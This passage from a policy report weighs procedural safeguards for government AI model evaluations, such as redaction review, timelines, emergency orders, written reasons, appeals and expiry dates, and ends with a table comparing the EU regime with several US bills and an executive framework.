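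A compulsory regime could take the decision about what to publish away from the developer. The evaluator would write the report, the developer would propose redactions with reasons, and a neutral official would rule on them within, say, ten days. The published version would mark every cut and give a general reason for it. The regulator and a legislative committee would receive the full text. If the report criticised the regulator, someone else should approve the cuts.

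### What the safeguards cost

Safeguards meant to protect banks from arbitrary examiners can also slow competent examiners in dealing with a badly run bank. In the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors said the agency's culture had changed in the years before the failure. They had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks, gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion and show that they were following due process. No formal policy required this, but collecting the extra evidence took time and contributed to the delay.

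A bank examination can occupy a team of up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks, according to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). The rigid structure of these examinations makes it hard to cut corners, but it also prevents supervisors from treating a small problem lightly or responding quickly to change. Suppose an AI evaluation took six weeks, the developer's reply three, and a written decision another four. The decision would arrive 13 weeks after testing began, and a developer that updated its model every month would have released three newer versions by then.

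In an emergency, officials could use a 14-day order to act first, provided they gave full reasons within a week and defended them before a judge by the end of the second week. Ordinary orders are not urgent, so the 13 weeks may be a reasonable time to spend getting the decision right.

Written reasons for a decision might expose an intelligence source or explain an attack to people who would like to use it, and officials can't make that information secret again once it is public. They can deal with most of this risk by writing a public version and a confidential annex.

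Expiry dates take up officials' time and give companies a reason to stall until an order lapses. A law can discourage stalling by pausing an order's time limit while a developer withholds access. An expiry date for a whole power can also prompt a legislature to tighten it. Section 702 had an expiry date, and when Congress renewed the law in April 2024, it added restrictions on FBI searches and set another deadline two years later. But a legislature too divided to pass anything could let a useful power lapse by accident.

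### Safeguards in five regimes

The EU has the most complete set of known safeguards, and its main gap is publication. The American bills are harder to judge. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process and civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, but the transparency they describe would be required of developers rather than the government. When they published their outline in November, they were still asking for comments on the text. Hashim and colleagues compare who would test and block models under the three bills, but do not cover reasons, appeals or expiry.

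A bill that didn't mention appeals could still allow them, because the Administrative Procedure Act would apply unless Congress exempted the new regulator, as it did for export controls. The Act also requires an agency to give brief grounds when it refuses an application. A sponsor who wants a reliable appeal would therefore need to check whether the bill exempts the regulator from the Act, as well as whether it provides for appeals.

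In the table, "unknown" means that the safeguard is unconfirmed. The bill or framework may still contain it.

| | EU regime | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | American executive framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes, but vague for recalls | Government would set standards; whether it must publish them is unknown | Unknown | July text defines catastrophic risk; revised text unknown | None; the framework is secret and the benchmark classified |
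| Written reasons | Required | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No known requirement |
| Appeal | EU courts; suing does not suspend an order | Sponsors promise due process; route unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No known route; the president's order creates no enforceable rights |
| Publication of findings | Allowed, but no duty to publish evaluation results | Unknown | Unknown | July text sends audit reports to government and developer; public release unknown | No known requirement |
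| Limits on use of information | Secrecy rules, plus limits on reuse in general EU law | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Expiry | Time limits on fines, but none on the powers or on interim measures | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, though a president can revoke the order |
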